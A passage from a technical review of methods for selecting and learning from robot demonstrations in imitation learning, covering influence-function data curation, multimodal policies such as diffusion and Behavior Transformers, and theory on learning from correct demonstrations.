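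Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, ask a more exact question: how would the policy's expected return change without one particular demonstration? Let J(D) be the expected return of a policy trained on dataset D. The leave-one-out effect of a demonstration ξ is

J(D without ξ) − J(D).

Measuring this directly for 300 demonstrations would take 300 further training runs, each followed by enough rollouts to detect a small change. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They start from the trained policy and calculate what would happen if ξ had slightly more weight, ε, in the training loss. The rate at which the expected return changes with ε is

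Ψ(ξ) = −∇J(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(ξ; θ),

where θ stands for the policy's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient ∇ℓ, with the minus sign, is the direction in which ξ pulls the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss, and its inverse converts that pull into the change that training would really make, given that the other demonstrations pull back. The gradient ∇J then says whether the change would raise or lower the expected return. Removing one of n demonstrations corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the return should change by about −Ψ(ξ)/n.

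Nobody can compute ∇J directly, because it depends on the physics of the task and on a reward that is usually unknown. Agia and colleagues estimate it from rollouts with a standard identity from reinforcement learning, which gives

Ψ(ξ) = E_τ[(R(τ)/T) Σ Σ Ψ_a((s′, a′), (s, a))].

The average is over rollouts τ of T steps, and R(τ) is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The sums run over every pair (s′, a′) in the rollout and every pair (s, a) in the demonstration. Ψ_a measures how much extra weight on the recorded pair (s, a) changes the log-probability of the robot's action a′. A demonstration therefore scores well if it made the actions in successful rollouts more likely, and badly if it made the actions in failed ones more likely. CUPID ranks the demonstrations by Ψ and keeps the top ones.

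In practice the calculation is quite approximate. It compresses the gradients with random projections and simplifies H. It also needs the probability of an action, which is hard to differentiate for a diffusion policy. The training loss is the obvious substitute but worked poorly, so Agia and colleagues used the squared size of the network's noise prediction, which earlier research on diffusion models had found more accurate. The best evidence for the scores is therefore how well the resulting policies perform.

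On three robomimic tasks with demonstrations from several operators, DemInf selected the demonstrations with the best quality labels, but policies trained on CUPID's selections did as well or better. The labels were generally an unreliable guide to how a demonstration affected the policy. For Lift, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. For Square, removing almost any demonstrations, even those with low quality labels, made the diffusion policy worse. Filtering clearly helped only on Transport, the hardest of the three tasks.

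### Two ways to move a recycling bin

In the most relevant of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a physical robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf using one of two strategies. In 80 demonstrations a person slid the bin into place, and in 40 the person first picked it up and moved it. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin, a change the robot could not see, so that sliding became unreliable. Before curation, a diffusion policy trained on a random subset of the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. After curation with CUPID, the policy used pick-and-place more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

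DemInf gave the pick-and-place demonstrations lower scores because their actions varied more, and the policy trained on its selection kept sliding. So did the policy trained with a version of CUPID that also penalized outlying actions, even though that penalty had improved results on robomimic. Demo-SCORE could not run because it had no successful rollouts to learn from. In this case, judging demonstrations by their effect on the policy preserved more of a rarer strategy than a consistency score would have.

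CUPID could work from failures alone because the sliding demonstrations had made the failed actions more likely, so they scored lower than the pick-and-place demonstrations, which had contributed less to those failures. But failed slides are not evidence that pick-and-place works. The pick-and-place demonstrations would presumably have ranked higher in the first round even if that strategy had failed too.

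The result also depended on running the rollouts with the altered bin. With the original bin, sliding would presumably have succeeded, and there would have been no reason for the scores to be higher for pick-and-place.

Another test shows why Agia and colleagues trace outcomes to demonstrations instead of classifying states. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if the book stood alone and vertically if another lay on top. Most demonstrations with a white background were horizontal pulls, and the policy learned to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. It succeeded in 44% of attempts. Demo-SCORE's classifier appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when they occurred. CUPID instead lowered the scores of the horizontal pulls in front of a white background, and success rose to 84%.

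### The obstacle example with two kinds of policy

The ten-demonstration example is small enough to calculate leave-one-out effects exactly. A policy trained with squared error steers at the mean heading, −0.36, and crashes. Removing a demonstration with heading a changes the mean to (−3.6 − a)/9.

| Demonstration removed | Its return | New heading | Result | Relative influence on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
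| One left-hand pass | 10 | −0.29 | crash | +0.64 |
| The careless pass | 7 | −0.33 | crash | +0.24 |
| One right-hand pass | 10 | −0.51 | clears the obstacle | −1.36 |

Removing any one of the three right-hand demonstrations saves the robot, so a faultless demonstration counts as harmful. Removing the careless one changes nothing.

The last column applies the influence formula to a policy whose steering varies randomly around the mean. Without this randomness, a tiny change in heading would not change the return, and every influence would be zero. Extra weight on a demonstration moves the mean toward that demonstration's heading. The current mean, −0.36, is closer to the left edge of the obstacle than to the right, so moving it left raises the chance of success. The careless demonstration therefore gets a positive score, higher than those of three faultless ones. The formula slightly underestimates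 the effect of removal, predicting a new heading of −0.496, which would still just hit the obstacle.

A supporter of this view can accept every result in the table. The right-hand demonstrations do cause this policy to crash, and removing one prevents the crash. On this account, a demonstration is harmful only in relation to a particular policy, so it can be harmful even when the person drove faultlessly.

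The result changes if the policy can represent both modes. If it chooses each heading as often as the demonstrators did, its average return is 9.7. Removing the careless demonstration raises this to 10, and removing any other lowers it to 9.67, so the careless demonstration now correctly counts as the only harmful one.

The verdict can be right even if the robot records only success or failure. Suppose its steering has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. It will then hit the obstacle in about 16% of its attempts to copy the careless pass at −0.6, which the person completed without a crash, and practically never when it copies the others. Its overall success rate is 98.4%, which would rise to 100% without the careless demonstration and fall to 98.2% without any one of the others. Demo-SCORE should also give the right verdict here if its classifier is smooth enough to lower the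 score of headings close to the crashes.

Such a small effect is hard to measure, though. In about one in five batches of 100 rollouts, the robot wouldn't crash at all, so there would be no evidence against the careless driver.

### Quality over Quantity: influence on a validation set

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use influence functions too, but measure the effect on a small validation set of good demonstrations instead of on the return. Their method, QoQ, gives each recorded pair the score

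max over (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′)ᵀ g(s, a),

where (s′, a′) ranges over the validation pairs and g is the gradient of log π(a | s), scaled to length 1. The score is high if learning from the recorded pair would move the policy's parameters in the same direction as learning from some validation pair. This version leaves out the matrix H, which makes it much cheaper. QoQ then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the best demonstrations.

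Taking the maximum instead of the average matters when there are several strategies. The squared-error policy in the obstacle example has one parameter, so each gradient is either +1 or −1. Suppose the validation set contains two left-hand passes and one right-hand pass. With averaging, each left-hand demonstration scores 0.33 and each right-hand one scores −0.33, only because the validation set has fewer right-hand passes. With the maximum, they all score 1, because each matches at least one pass in the validation set. The careless demonstration also scores 1, because it pulls the mean in the same direction as the left-hand ones. A larger network might distinguish it from them.

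The protection fails if the validation set leaves out a strategy. If the set contained only left-hand passes, every right-hand demonstration would score −1. Lee and colleagues typically used 10 randomly selected validation demonstrations, which could easily miss a rare strategy, as could CAIL's few ranked trajectories.

QoQ selects whole demonstrations because, in early experiments, selecting individual state-action pairs kept too many grasping moments and filtered out reaching motions and "diverse, multimodal successful strategies." The main tests, however, measured how well QoQ separated successful demonstrations from failed ones. In the table, accuracy is the share of selected state-action pairs that came from successful demonstrations. QoQ was given the number of successful demonstrations to find.

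| Data | QoQ accuracy | Best alternative | Policy success with QoQ | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can-Paired (simulated): 100 successes, 100 failures | 99.4% | 67.8% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Picking up a banana (physical): 60 successes, 40 failures | 83.6% | 67.3% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

These are large improvements, but the failures in Can-Paired were deliberate, and neither test measured whether a second good strategy survived. A third test came closer to measuring usefulness among good demonstrations. The training data showed people moving a peach, a mango, a snack and a packet of gum, and the validation set showed a banana. A policy trained on the half of the data that QoQ ranked highest moved the banana successfully in 93.3% of attempts, more often than a policy trained on all the data.

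Mandlekar and colleagues compared policies' prediction loss on held-out demonstrations with their success at the task, and found that a low loss does not guarantee success. Lee and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using rollouts as the validation set. In a cabinet-opening task, they ran a policy 20 times, and it succeeded 5 times and failed 15 times. They then scored each demonstration by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the failures. A policy trained on the 100 highest-scoring of the 150 demonstrations did better than the original policy.

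### Demonstrations that matter together

The effect of one demonstration depends on which others remain. In the obstacle example, once one right-hand pass has been removed, removing a left-hand pass as well moves the heading to −0.45, and the robot crashes again. Removing a left-hand pass made no difference to the outcome when all ten demonstrations were present, but after the right-hand pass is removed, every left-hand pass is needed to prevent a crash.

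CUPID does not account for this, because it scores every demonstration once and adds up the scores. A person also has to choose how many demonstrations to remove. Removing one right-hand pass is enough here, but a filter set to remove three would remove every right-hand pass. Agia and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that later methods should consider how diverse the selected set is as a whole.

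*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) presents such a method. It records each demonstration's estimated effect on every rollout, whereas CUPID keeps only the total. Two demonstrations may have the same total but support different rollouts. TUCO first picks out the demonstrations that raise the expected return. It then selects from these one at a time, favoring those with a large total and those whose pattern of effects differs from the patterns already selected. If a left-hand and a right-hand demonstration had equal totals, CUPID would not favor one of each over two of the same, while TUCO would.

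On robomimic's Square task, a policy trained on the half of the data that TUCO selected succeeded 14.2 percentage points more often than one trained on the half that CUPID selected. In tests that moved policies from one simulator to another, considering the set as a whole added only 2.1 points on average, or 3.0 when the method could keep at most a quarter of the data.

Zhu and colleagues also trained physical robots on three tasks with 600 demonstrations selected from 1,200 simulated ones, using 10 successful real rollouts per task to score them. Average success was 85.8% with TUCO, 73.3% with CUPID and 25.8% with random selection. Training on all the simulated data also gave 25.8%, so the improvement came from which demonstrations they used, not how many.

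TUCO would not keep the right-hand demonstrations for a squared-error policy. They have a negative influence on that policy, so they fail the first test, and TUCO considers diversity only among demonstrations that pass.

### Cost, and whether the verdict carries over

All these methods need a trained policy before they can score demonstrations, and most also need rollouts. Agia and colleagues used 100 rollouts per task in simulation and 25 on the physical robot. Their rankings settled after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square and after 50 to 100 on Transport. Estimating the influence of every demonstration took about as much compute as training the policy.

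That calculation is practical for a small network but not for a robot model with billions of parameters. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the standard version would take about 8,055 GPU-hours for 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks. It reduces this to 25.7 GPU-hours by compressing the gradients layer by layer and keeping only the main directions of the matrix H. In simulation, the model succeeded in 30.3% of attempts when trained on the half of the data that this method ranked highest, compared with 29.4% when trained on all the data. On six physical tasks, success was 68% with the highest-ranked two-thirds of the demonstrations, 60% with all of them and 50% with a random two-thirds. Physical rollouts remain an obstacle because faster computing doesn't reduce the time they take.

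Scoring the data with a small policy and training a large one on the selected demonstrations can save money. Agia and colleagues tried this on the recycling-bin task and on tying a knot, and the large model improved both times, though they warn that the selected data are "not completely model agnostic." Xu and colleagues removed the 10% of demonstrations that one large model ranked lowest and trained its successor on the rest. This raised the successor's average success rate from 41.3% to 52.5%. They compared the result with training on the full dataset, so removing any 10% might have produced some of the gain.

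In the knot and bin experiments, both the small and the large policy were flexible enough to fit all the demonstrated behavior. The obstacle example suggests that this flexibility matters, because someone who used scores from a squared-error policy to choose demonstrations for a more flexible one would delete the right-hand route and keep the careless pass.

### Whether losing a route is a cost or the aim

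Researchers who judge demonstrations by their effect on the policy disagree about whether a good dataset should keep a rare but valid strategy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* treats the loss of such strategies as part of its aim, which is to favor the most reliable strategy over the widest coverage. The paper acknowledges that filtering may leave the policy with fewer familiar states, so it recommends Demo-SCORE for the last stage of training and not for pretraining, where a wider range of behavior may help. Lee and colleagues instead treat the loss of successful strategies as a fault to correct.

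If the test conditions never change, the first position is hard to dispute. In the earlier case, where the robot succeeds in 95% of left-hand passes and 90% of right-hand ones, a policy that goes left two-thirds of the time has a 93.3% success rate. Deleting the right-hand demonstrations would raise this to 95%.

Suppose that something blocks the left side in a share b of runs. The policy trained only on the left-hand route succeeds with probability 0.95(1 − b). The policy trained on both routes, if it picks a side without checking for the blockage, succeeds with probability 0.63(1 − b) + 0.30. The two are equal when b is about 6%. If the left is blocked more often than that, deleting the right-hand demonstrations lowers the success rate. A policy that could detect the blockage and choose the open side would do better than either, at any b, but training it requires the right-hand demonstrations.

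The rollouts used for scoring may not include a case where the right-hand demonstrations are needed. If the left side is blocked in 5% of runs, a batch of 25 rollouts, the number Agia and colleagues used on their physical robot, has about a 28% chance of containing no blocked run. The right-hand demonstrations would then look like the less reliable half of the data. After a filter has removed them, further rollouts can show that the new policy fails when the left is blocked, but the remaining data contain no example of what to do instead.

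## Keeping every valid strategy and changing the learner

In the ten-demonstration example, a least-squares policy crashes on every run. Trained on the same data, a policy that picks each heading as often as the demonstrators did gets an average return of 9.7. The choice of learner therefore causes the crashes, and deleting the right-hand passes prevents them but discards a good route.

Leaving the data unfiltered keeps both routes in case something blocks one of them. It also lets demonstrators work however suits them. A learner that can handle both strategies doesn't need a score to distinguish an unusual route from an error.

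People who prefer to change the learner disagree about what it should do. Most robotics researchers want a policy that reproduces all the demonstrated strategies. Some theorists argue that the learner needs only one good action in each situation, and that matching how often the demonstrators chose each action is unnecessarily hard.

### Choosing a cluster, then correcting it

Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, turn the prediction of a continuous action into a choice among clusters:

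1. Group all the recorded actions into k clusters with k-means and store each cluster's center.
2. Rewrite each recorded action as the nearest center plus an offset.
3. Train a transformer, which reads the last few observations, to predict the probability of each cluster and one offset per cluster. The offset error counts only for the cluster that contains the demonstrated action.
4. To act, sample a cluster from the predicted probabilities and add its offset to its center.

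The rule in step 3 prevents averaging across clusters, because a right-hand pass has no effect on the left-hand offset. With k = 2, the ten headings form one cluster around −0.943, which blends the careless pass with good ones, and another at +1. Both headings clear the obstacle. With k = 1, the policy outputs the overall mean and crashes. With k = 3, the careless heading gets its own cluster, and the policy copies it as a separate strategy.

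The training loss also affects how often the policy uses each cluster. The ordinary classification loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct cluster, would reproduce the demonstrators' shares of 60% left, 30% right and 10% careless. Shafiullah and colleagues use the focal loss, −(1 − p)^γ log p, which penalizes errors on low-probability clusters more heavily. With γ = 2, the best-fitting shares are about 49%, 35% and 16%, so the focal loss gives more weight to rare mistakes as well as rare strategies.

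In one test, a simulated arm had to push two blocks into two squares, in any order. After training on 1,000 scripted demonstrations, the Behavior Transformer placed both blocks in 71% of runs, while six other methods almost never did. The Behavior Transformer reached for the red block first in 54% of runs and the green one first in 46%, close to the even split in the data.

A policy can have a high success rate even if it has lost one of the demonstrated strategies. In one driving experiment, half the demonstrations turned left and half turned right. Least-squares cloning and the Behavior Transformer both reached the goal in 98% of runs, but the cloned policy always turned right, while the Behavior Transformer turned left in 34% of runs and right in 64%.

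On the block task, success fell to zero when a simpler network replaced the transformer, even with the clusters kept. Removing only the clusters cut success to a quarter of the full method's rate.

### Turning noise into an action

Diffusion policies do not require choosing a number of clusters. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to recorded actions and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy action, the noise level and the robot's observation. To act, the policy starts with pure noise, subtracts part of the predicted noise, usually adds a little fresh noise, and repeats. On a physical robot, ten such steps took about a tenth of a second.

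Training the network to minimize squared error does not bring back the averaging problem, because the network also receives the noisy action as input. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the average of the clean actions that could have produced that noisy action, and this average changes as the noise shrinks.

Suppose the noisy heading is 0.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, any of the ten demonstrations could have produced this heading, and their weighted average is −0.32. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the heading almost certainly came from a right-hand pass, and the average is 1.00. Early steps therefore pull the heading toward the middle, while later steps pull it toward one of the demonstrated headings. The random start and the noise along the way can change which side the policy chooses. A perfectly trained diffusion policy would go left 60% of the time,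 right 30% and carelessly left 10%.

Chi and colleagues illustrated this with a robot that pushes a T-shaped block and can go around it on either side. Their policy used both sides about equally often and kept to one side within each run. Two earlier methods favored one side, and the Behavior Transformer did not keep to one side within a run.

On the two-block task, a diffusion policy built on a transformer placed both blocks in 94% of runs, compared with 71% for the Behavior Transformer. A diffusion policy built on a convolutional network managed only 11%, so a method that can in principle represent every strategy may still fail to carry any of them out. On a kitchen task, where people had completed four jobs in varying orders, the two diffusion policies completed at least four in 96% and 99% of runs, compared with 44% for the Behavior Transformer.

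Repeated denoising is slow for a robot that must react quickly. *PRISM* (Bhaskar, Tokekar and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate action sequences in a single pass of the network. Its main training loss measures the distance from each demonstration to the nearest eligible candidate, which encourages the candidates to cover all the demonstrated strategies. According to the paper, earlier versions of this approach often drifted toward midpoints because they checked each candidate only against its own demonstration. PRISM checks candidates against every demonstration in the training batch. In physical tests, it ran at 30 to 50 control steps per second and had a success rate 10% to 25% higher than that of diffusion policies.

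### Why chunks help a robot commit

A policy that represents both routes can still switch between them, but predicting several actions at once gives it fewer chances to do so. In the earlier example, a policy that chose a side independently at each of five steps stayed on one side in about 17% of runs. If it planned all five steps as a single chunk, it would never switch.

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced action chunking to robot imitation with ACT, the policy that Demo-SCORE later used. The main aim was to limit compounding error. ACT predicts the next k actions from one observation, so it makes 1/k as many decisions per task. In the earlier example with 150 steps and one error per thousand decisions, ten-step chunks would lower the worst-case bound from 22.5 to 2.25. This assumes that the policy gets a whole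 chunk wrong no more often than a single action, which is optimistic.

Chunks also help with pauses, such as the one at the drawer handle. A single chunk can cover the rest of the pause and the start of the pull, in the right order. Chi and colleagues found that two policies that did not predict chunks often got stuck on physical robots unless someone removed the pauses from the data.

Long chunks make a robot slower to react. In Chi and colleagues' tests, carrying out eight steps before replanning worked best on most tasks. Chunking helps a robot commit to a strategy only if each chunk follows just one. Yang's least-squares policy failed when it planned ten steps at a time, probably because it was committing to an average of several routes.

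ACT handles variety in demonstrations differently from a diffusion policy. During training, a second network compresses each demonstrated action sequence into a "style variable", which the policy receives as an extra input. At run time, Zhao and colleagues set this variable to zero, so ACT always responds to the same observation in the same way. It can learn from people with different styles but doesn't reproduce their variety.

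To smooth the motion, ACT makes a new prediction at every step and averages all the predictions for the current moment. This could reintroduce mode averaging. If an older chunk predicts −1 and a newer one predicts +1, their equally weighted average is 0, which leads straight into the obstacle. The fixed style variable should make such conflicts rare, but the same smoothing would be dangerous in a policy that sampled a new strategy at every step. With ACT, the robot succeeded 80% to 90% of the time on tasks such as slotting in a battery, after about ten minutes of demonstrations per task.

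### Faithful copies of bad strategies

None of these policies can distinguish a good strategy from a bad one. If the ground on the right were rough and a pass there returned 6, a policy that copied the ten drivers faithfully would average 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.5, while always going left would return 10. The training data and the loss would be the same as when both sides return 10. PRISM's coverage objective has the same weakness. With candidates at −1 and +1, the careless demonstration would be 0.4 from its nearest candidate, and adding another candidate at −0.6 would reduce the loss.

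Chi and colleagues' results on robomimic suggest that the demonstrators' skill still matters. The table gives average success rates for their convolutional diffusion policy with camera images.

| Task | 200 Proficient-Human demonstrations | 300 Multi-Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% |
| Can | 97% | 96% |
| Square | 92% | 84% |
| Transport | 93% | 69% |

On the two harder tasks, the policy did worse with more demonstrations of mixed skill than with a smaller set of good ones. The Multi-Human data probably also contain more strategies, so skill may not explain the whole gap. On Square, the best saved version of the policy reached 98% with either dataset, so much of the difference there is in how reliably training produced a good policy.

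A flexible learner therefore reduces the need to remove unusual demonstrations, but it still needs some way to identify bad ones. But filtering is not worthwhile on every dataset, since none of Xu and colleagues' filters for robomimic significantly improved a diffusion policy.

### When any correct answer will do

When the task is a single decision, a learner that copies the demonstrators perfectly earns exactly their average return. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, question whether the learner should copy them at all. A math problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or wording, and a student needs to write only one of them.

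In their setting, the learner receives questions x, each with one answer y from a demonstrator. The reward r*(x, y), which the learner never sees, is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The learner's value is its probability of answering a new question correctly, and the goal is to come within ε of the demonstrator's value. In the obstacle example, each scene is a question and each heading is an answer.

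Every guarantee of this kind needs some assumption that limits what the learner has to consider. The usual one is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small class Π. If the demonstrator is also optimal, a maximum likelihood policy fitted to m examples falls short by at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m,

with probability at least 1 − δ. But Π must describe how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. With two correct sides, a driver might always go left, always go right or choose evenly. If this habit can differ from scene to scene, 100 scenes allow 3¹⁰⁰ different drivers, all of them faultless.

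Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward belongs to a known, finite class R, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. A single reward model that accepts both sides covers all 3¹⁰⁰ drivers. They prove that, when the demonstrator is optimal, this assumption is strictly weaker than assuming a small class of demonstrators. Any small class of demonstrators can be turned into an equally small class of rewards by counting as correct whatever each demonstrator might answer, but the reverse is not true.

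### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Suppose only the left side is ever correct under one reward model, and both sides are correct under another. The first model is true, and the demonstrator always goes left. A policy could go left in every training scene and right in every new one. The second reward model allows the right-hand choices, and the policy has the highest possible likelihood because likelihood depends only on the recorded scenes. If nearly all future scenes are new, this policy nearly always fails.

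A defender of cloning can reply that a policy that always goes left has the same likelihood, and that a neural network would probably learn that policy. The example shows that maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee success here, not that cloning usually fails.

Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can still fail when such odd policies are ruled out. Suppose each reward model is allowed only one policy, which chooses uniformly at random among the answers the model accepts. There is a single question and there are two reward models. Model A accepts ten answers, model B accepts eleven, and they share only one. Model B is correct, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. Over m examples, the likelihood is (1/10)^m under A's policy and (1/11)^m under B's. Maximum likelihood therefore picks A's policy, which is right only one time in ten, and A's advantage in likelihood grows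 with more examples.

The failure in this second case comes from assuming that the demonstrator uses all correct answers equally often, not from having to break a tie. A flexible policy would learn the shared answer for this one question but would again have no guarantee on new ones.

### Voting among reward models

Joshi and colleagues' learner gives every reward model in R a weight of 1 and then repeats four steps:

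1. Read the next question.
2. Give the answer whose supporters, the reward models that accept it, have the largest total weight.
3. See the demonstrator's answer.
4. Set the weight of every model that rejects the demonstrator's answer to 0. Double the weight of every model that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's. Leave the rest unchanged.

In both failure cases above, this learner is right from the start, because it chooses the answer that both reward models accept.

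The learner gets no feedback on whether its answers are correct, yet it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. Its answer always has at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so step 4 removes at least as much weight as it adds. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value, |R|. The true reward model always accepts the demonstrator's answer, so its weight never falls, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed |R|. With a million reward models, the learner can make at most 19 mistakes. A simpler rule, an unweighted vote among the models still consistent with the data, can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

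Suppose there are three reward models for the obstacle, which accept passing only on the left, only on the right, or on either side. The first left-hand demonstration eliminates "only right", and the first right-hand one eliminates "only left", leaving only the model that accepts both. A right-hand pass counts as evidence that the right is acceptable, however few people chose it, whereas in DemInf's ranking with k = 5 the left-hand majority could outweigh it.

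This depends on every demonstration being correct. If the true model rejects −0.6, one careless demonstration eliminates it for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a softer rule for imperfect demonstrators and for rewards between 0 and 1. It multiplies a model's weight by

(1 + γ)^(learner's shortfall) × (1 − γ)^(demonstrator's shortfall),

where each shortfall is the gap from the best reward possible under that model. If a return of 10 counts as 1, the careless pass has a shortfall of 0.3 under the true model. With γ = 0.5 and a faultless answer from the learner, the true model keeps 81% of its weight.

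To turn this into a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the m demonstrations once, saves its policy from every round, and picks one of them at random for each new question. If the demonstrations are optimal, its value falls short of the best possible by at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m,

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible or correct answers doesn't appear in the bound. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, Syed and Schapire published a similar method in 2007. The newer one needs only a single pass through the data and has a better guarantee for near-optimal demonstrators.

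### What the guarantee leaves out

Cloning treats matching the demonstrator's reward and matching the demonstrator's choices as one goal, but the theory separates them. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner can match the reward without any data, but it still could not match the demonstrator's choices on an unlimited supply of new questions.

For the same reason, the learner need not preserve variety. It can always go left and still satisfy the guarantee, as long as going left is correct. Losing variety this way does less harm than deleting the right-hand demonstrations, because a scene with the left side blocked is a different input. If the reward models capture a general rule such as avoiding obstacles, what the learner learned from other scenes can still lead it to go right.

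This condition is demanding because someone has to supply the class of reward models. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because assumptions about what people want are now built into that class and into the limits placed on the demonstrators' errors. The learner only needs to do well under every plausible reward model, without identifying the true one.

Computation is a bigger obstacle, because a direct implementation has to store and update a weight for every reward model. Even ten adjustable parameters of 32 bits each could produce 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶, models. The guarantee also treats a whole answer as one decision. It extends to tasks with many steps if each action has a predictable result, which isn't the case for a robot whose grip sometimes slips.

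Joshi and colleagues present supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns from expert answers to prompts, as an example of their problem. Developers normally train these models by maximum likelihood, even though users mostly want one good answer rather than a sample of how experts write. It is still unclear whether voting among reward models could replace maximum likelihood in practice, and the first question is which reward models to use.

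### Several responses to one question

Joshi and colleagues also considered a learner that may give k answers and is counted as correct if at least one of them is correct. With optimal demonstrations, the maximum number of mistakes falls from log₂|R| to log₍ₖ₊₁₎|R|. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) found a larger benefit when the demonstrator is imperfect, in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*. A learner that gives one answer needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε² in the worst case, while a learner that gives two or more needs a number proportional to 1/ε.

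In their example, a question has two possible answers, only one of which is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, which is 52% of the time for ε = 0.01. A learner that can give only one answer has to work out which answer is slightly more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that can give two answers gives both, so it always includes the correct one.

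The learner chooses its answers one at a time, each time picking the one with the most support among reward models that its earlier answers do not satisfy. If it could not tell which side of the obstacle was correct, it would propose one heading on each side, so it would no longer have to determine whether the minority route is a mistake.

The table uses the two papers' upper bounds to show how many demonstrations are enough to come within 0.01 of the demonstrator's value with 95% probability, assuming a million reward models. The true requirements may be much lower.

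| Answers allowed | Demonstrator | Sufficient demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | optimal | about 26,500 |
| 1 | any quality | about 32 million |
| 2 | any quality | about 7,000 |
| 16 | any quality | about 2,500 |

A stricter test requires one policy to match the demonstrator under every reward model at once. Under this test, allowing two answers still gives the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε, but allowing more than two may not help further when ε is small.

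The comparison also favors the learner because it sets the learner's best answer against the demonstrator's only one. Someone or something has to pick that best answer. A programmer can test several pieces of code, but a robot can drive past an obstacle only once, so it would need a reliable way to check each heading before moving. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect checker to later work.

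The guarantee covers demonstrations of "any quality", but it is relative to the demonstrator's average, so bad demonstrations can still do harm. If half of the recorded drivers had crashed, a policy that crashed half the time would meet the guarantee. Removing those crashes before training would raise the standard the learner has to match, but only if the person removing them could tell a crash from an unusual route.

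## How often demonstration data really contain several strategies

When demonstrators often act in clearly different ways in the same situation, consistency scores discard good data, and learners that keep every strategy are worth the extra effort. The scores do little harm when such differences are rare, and two recent studies found few of them in simulated datasets that robotics researchers commonly use.

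### Counting the modes in each state

Datres and colleagues built an estimator of the number of modes in each state. Robot data come without mode labels, and exactly the same state almost never occurs twice. Simply clustering the actions from a group of similar states would overcount, because slightly different states can call for different actions even when everyone follows one strategy. The estimator therefore allows for differences between states:

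1. Pick a state and find similar states in other demonstrations of the same task, taking at most one from each demonstration.
2. Take the next 10 or 30 actions after each of these states, and compress each sequence to two numbers.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the states and compressed actions together, and use it to calculate the distribution of actions at exactly the chosen state.
4. Draw 4,096 samples from this distribution and move each one uphill to a peak. Samples that reach the same peak belong to the same mode.
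5. Count the modes that contain at least 2.5% of the samples.

In the ten-demonstration example, this should give two modes, with about 70% of the samples on the left and 30% on the right. If the mixture had a separate peak at the careless heading, there would be three modes.

Datres and colleagues checked the estimator on their four navigation tasks, where they knew the number of routes. It gave 2.00, 4.00, 15.97 and 15.92 for tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 routes. This was an easy test, because each task had 1,000 demonstrations that used the routes equally often. A route that only one demonstrator in 50 took would fall below the 2.5% cut-off.

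They then sampled 1,000 states from each of six robot datasets. LIBERO and Meta-World are collections of simulated tasks with language instructions. Tissue grasping is the team's own task on a physical robot.

| Dataset | Demonstrations | Modes per state, next 10 actions | Modes per state, next 30 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 206 | 1.068 | 1.005 |
| LIBERO | 1,693 | 1.014 | 1.027 |
| Meta-World | 2,500 | 1.037 | 1.067 |
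| Pushing two blocks | 600 | 1.136 | 1.164 |
| Kitchen | 566 | 1.143 | 1.231 |
| Tissue grasping | 90 | 1.468 | 2.267 |

If no state has more than two modes, the average number of modes per state minus 1 is the share of states with two. At the longer horizon, demonstrators would then have had a real choice in about 23% of the Kitchen states but only 0.5% of the Push-T states.

Small differences between the simulated datasets may not mean much. The tissue demonstrators used exactly two strategies, but the estimate was 2.27. That error of 0.27 is larger than the amount by which any simulated dataset's estimate exceeds 1. The estimate also depends on how similar two states must be to count as neighbors. When Datres and colleagues tightened the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 on their distance scale, the Kitchen estimate fell to exactly 1.

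A low count can also mean that too few demonstrations passed near the chosen state. Suppose 30% of demonstrators go right and the rest go left. If a state has only three neighbors, there is a 37% chance that all three went the same way, and the estimator would find one mode instead of two.

### A coarser measure of variety

Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, found much more variety with a simpler measure. They sorted the states and the actions into ten clusters each, then calculated the share of states in each state cluster whose actions fell in the most common action cluster for that group. This majority ratio is 1 if similar states always have similar actions, and 0.1 if the actions are spread evenly across the ten clusters. It was 0.63 for a robot arm lifting an object, 0.55 for pushing one, 0.42 for a walking robot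 and 0.30 for a robot hand turning a block.

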